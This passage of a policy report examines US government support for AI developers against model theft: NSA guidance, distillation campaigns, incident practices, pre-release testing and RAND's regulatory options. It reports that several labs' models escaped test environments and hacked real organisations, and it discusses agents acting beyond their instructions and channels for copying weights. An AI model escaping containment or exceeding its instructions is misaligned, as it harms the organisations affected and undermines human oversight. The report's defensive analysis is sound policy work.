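| NSA guidance required by a December 2025 law | Theft by hostile states | Nothing, unless it helps to write it | Advice, once NSA issues it |
| Partnerships under a June 2026 memorandum | Theft and sabotage | Access to its systems, or names of staff to vet | Threat intelligence, red-team exercises and other help |
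| September 2026 warning | Copying a model through its answers | Nothing | The names of six companies, their methods and countermeasures |
| October 2026 incident guidance | AI agents that exceed their instructions | Reports of incidents | Ten recommended practices |
| Commerce Department agreements | What models can do | Models, often with fewer safeguards | Test results and feedback |
| June 2026 executive order | Models' hacking abilities | Up to 30 days' early access | A decision on whether the model is sensitive, and a say in who gets it first |

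### Guidance and partnerships against state theft

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the US defence act that became law on December 18, 2025, requires NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. NSA has to identify weaknesses specific to advanced AI, and the parts of the development process and supply chain that would help a rival most. The second task suits an intelligence agency, because if NSA knew that a rival had plenty of chips but poor training methods, it could advise developers to guard their methods first.

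Congress let NSA work with companies "on a voluntary basis", so a developer may decline and NSA does not have to ask. Senator Young's bill would have had NSA staff interview experts and visit developers' sites, but section 6601 requires neither. Officials who write guidance without such visits could easily miss how developers actually store their weights.

NSA does not appear to have published the guidance by early December 2026, almost a year after the law passed. Section 6601 sets no deadline and lets NSA issue the guidance in classified form, so some developers may already have a version that isn't public.

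The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) goes beyond written advice. In June it gave NSA, the Pentagon and other bodies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". Besides red-team exercises and staff vetting, the partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint security research, and technical support of the kind NSA gives defence contractors. NSA could extend that support to developers fairly quickly because it already runs the services. The 120 days ended by late October, but it is unclear which developers have joined or what they have received.

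NSA's part of this work belongs to its AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center because the administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The centre is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which serves defence contractors. Its purpose, according to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Frontier developers that sell to the Pentagon fit that purpose better than those that don't, although the memorandum doesn't distinguish between them.

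### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by asking the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. Companies also use it legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission. The agencies think the campaigns began by late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew about them. The companies allegedly hid their location by going through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route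 when a provider blocked them.

The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance. They also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing why.

The third recommendation is that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers share what they see. Government help could matter most here. If someone copying a model uses 30 accounts at each of five providers, each provider sees only 30 unusual accounts among millions, while an agency that sees all 150 might spot the pattern.

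Distillation and theft of the weights need separate defences, because someone distilling a model gets access to it as a customer. Armed guards and an isolated network would not stop that person, and even a perfect filter for suspicious accounts would not stop an engineer from copying the weights.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). In October the government responded with ten voluntary practices, published by NIST, NSA and CISA as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies advise developers to give an AI agent only the access it needs, limit it to a list of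 approved network addresses, and prepare a way to stop it quickly. Other practices cover drills, evidence and notifying the government.

This guidance is mainly about a model's own behaviour. The agencies define an incident as significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. If a spy tricked an agent into sending out secret files, that would count as an ordinary attack, not as an incident.

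Some of the advice would still help against spies. For example, the agencies tell developers to find and restrict any channel an AI agent could use to copy model weights. Closing that channel would also stop a human thief from using it. A developer would need other advice about engineers recruited by spies and chips that have been tampered with.

Following the guidance could also be expensive. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their tests, because people cannot read so much data. The agencies warn against relying on AI alone for this, so a developer that took the advice would probably need more staff or slower tests. NSA (2026) "strongly" encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices, but it cannot make them.

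### What Britain offers

NCSC in Britain and CISA in the US published guidelines for secure AI development in 2023. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation, and include the risk that an attacker could copy a model by taking its weights or by querying it. Like the October guidance, they are voluntary and free to read. Frontier developers can also use NPSA's advice on insider threats and building security, but the subsidised reviews are only for smaller firms.

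The AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, tests models' capabilities and safeguards with the developers' agreement. It has much more experience of frontier models than most security advisers, but testing a model's safeguards is different from searching a data centre. A British assessment of weight security would probably need both the institute's knowledge of AI and the two agencies' knowledge of spies. It is unclear how much the three already work together for developers in private.

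### Testing models before release

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships. CAISI can test models before and after release, including on classified systems, and had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can see what a malicious user could do with the model.

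The centre has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its leadership may also change. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials.

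The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives NSA a larger role. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, and may also help choose those partners.

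Testing can create a security problem. If a developer gives the government a copy of the weights, that copy needs the same protection as the developer's own. Letting testers use the model on the developer's servers would avoid the extra copy, but the developer could then see what they were testing. The order calls for safeguards against hackers and insiders while the government has access, but leaves the details to the agencies.

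### How free developers are to refuse

The order's text is clearly voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still pass a licensing law and agencies could still use their powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so if officials held up a developer's model, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order itself.

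The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, suggests that early engagement could help a developer gain credibility with national security agencies. But another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, asks whether officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. It adds that a classified threshold lets the government widen its reviews without telling the public.

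Outsiders cannot calculate uptake either. In August 2026, NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the new testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

The government can also put pressure on developers in ways the order does not mention. It is a large customer, and Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep getting federal contracts. It also controls exports, and Horizon noted in June that the Commerce Department had just used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model.

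#### The reported pause on encryption work

The most direct challenge to the word "voluntary" is an Axios article from December 6, 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told NSA and the Commerce centre about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. This alarmed NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

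He also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". He reported that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models".

VandeHei does not name the models or his sources. "Rejected" could mean that officials refused to use a model themselves, advised against its release, or threatened consequences if the developer released it. Only the last would plainly contradict a voluntary system. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, repeated the account for The Next Web, which had not verified it.

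If the report is right, the two kinds of help are connected. When an agency doubts that a developer can keep dangerous work from a foreign state, it can help the developer improve its security or ask it to stop the work. Rebuilding a developer's defences takes years, so in an emergency officials will probably ask for a pause.

#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A better-documented case involves the Pentagon, which includes NSA. Anthropic asked the government for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work.

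On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The dispute was about how the government could use Claude, so it is not evidence that the government punishes companies for declining security help. But it shows that the Pentagon will use strong measures against a developer that resists it, and a developer deciding whether to let NSA test its network would reasonably take that into account.

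The June memorandum that offers help also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including one that no company should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example to keep sharing threat intelligence. A developer that lost its contracts could therefore still receive warnings, but only while an exception was in force.

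### Compliance and candour

Companies are more likely to follow advice from an adviser who can also obstruct them. Threatening German website owners with fines raised the repair rate, and a developer would probably fix a weakness faster if leaving it unfixed might delay its next model. But the developer would also have a reason not to disclose weaknesses the adviser had not found.

Suppose a developer knows of ten weaknesses. If the government adviser has no power over it, the developer might report eight and fix four of them. If the adviser could delay the developer's next model, the developer might report only four and fix them all. The number of repairs would be the same, but the adviser's agency would know about half as many weaknesses. With these invented figures, the adviser's power leads to more repairs only if the developer still reports at least five weaknesses.

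Inspectors can find some problems without being told, such as a broken fence visible from the road, but they could need weeks to find a forgotten copy of a model's weights without help from the engineers who know the system. An agency therefore relies more on what a frontier developer tells it than on what a warehouse owner does.

The encryption episode is a small test of this. The companies reported their progress to the government, which reportedly asked them to stop. A developer that makes a similar discovery next year might wait longer before reporting it, though there is no sign of such delays so far. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their findings jointly in December, and VandeHei reports that all three companies welcomed NSA's advice on replacing vulnerable encryption. They may have wanted the government's help with a problem that none of them could solve alone.

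NSA's director decides which models are sensitive, while NSA's own centre offers to help protect them. Separating these roles would reduce the conflict. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models instead. If NSA keeps both roles, it could promise in writing that its red team will not share a developer's weaknesses with the officials who review that developer's models, though the developer would find it hard to check that NSA kept the promise.

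### RAND's four options

The best-known comparison of the alternatives is a 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues. They examined seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts, and reviewed earlier research. They then rated four ways of improving security at AI developers.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
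|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | Low |
| Approval as a condition of selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | High |

Under the first option, Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department to oversee developers of high-risk models. The institute could inspect their sites, run its own penetration tests, fine them and suspend their operations. The second option would cover only companies that want federal business, and the main penalty would be losing approval. Under the third, an industry body would publish a register of certified developers and could remove any that failed an outside audit.

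The current American arrangements mostly resemble the fourth option. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to improve security only in certain areas and at companies that choose to take part, but it ties with industry certification for the best rating on burden. To make voluntary help more useful, they propose opening government penetration testing and staff vetting to AI developers.

These ratings are judgements drawn from case studies and interviews. Nobody has tried the four options on AI developers and measured the results. The "high" rating for mandatory standards applies to a system that works well. Mitch and colleagues found that such systems do worse when the body in charge lacks staff or expertise, and CISA's recent losses make that a serious risk in the United States.

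### For and against mandatory standards

One argument for a mandate is that a foreign state can choose the weakest target. If five developers have similar models and four accept help, the state can try to steal from the fifth. Even high uptake of a voluntary programme might not prevent this. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting, the chance that all five accept is only 59 percent.

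A mandate would also help careful developers compete. Limiting how many researchers can copy the weights slows research, so a developer that does this alone may fall behind. If every developer had to do it, none would lose ground to a domestic rival. The Manchester argument also applies, since much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people outside the company.

A published law might give developers more protection than they have now. Congress could specify who may hold back a model, on what grounds, how quickly they must decide and how a company can appeal. A company that complies with a private request from an intelligence agency has none of these safeguards. This argument depends partly on whether the Axios report is accurate, but the order's classified threshold raises the same concern.

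Mitch and colleagues, however, warn that strict requirements could slow innovation, keep small firms out of the market and weaken American companies against foreign ones. A mandate also needs a standard, and nobody has finished one for defending against the most capable states. If Congress wrote today's best guesses into law, developers might spend heavily on measures that their next data centre would make obsolete. The government would also need skilled assessors, who are already scarce.

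Developers may also fear that officials with the power to close unsafe data centres could threaten to close one because its owner had annoyed them. The California court's finding of retaliation makes this fear realistic, though it also shows that a company can win against the government in court.

Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier models are and whether market pressure is enough to make developers secure them. Someone who expects a stolen model to cause a catastrophe will accept higher costs than someone who expects the theft to reduce a company's sales. Congress could also combine the options by requiring the measures that experts already agree on, roughly RAND's SL1 and SL2, and leaving the harder levels to confidential cooperation until a tested standard exists. But SL2 is not meant to stop leading state hackers, so until then the defences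 that matter most against them would remain voluntary.
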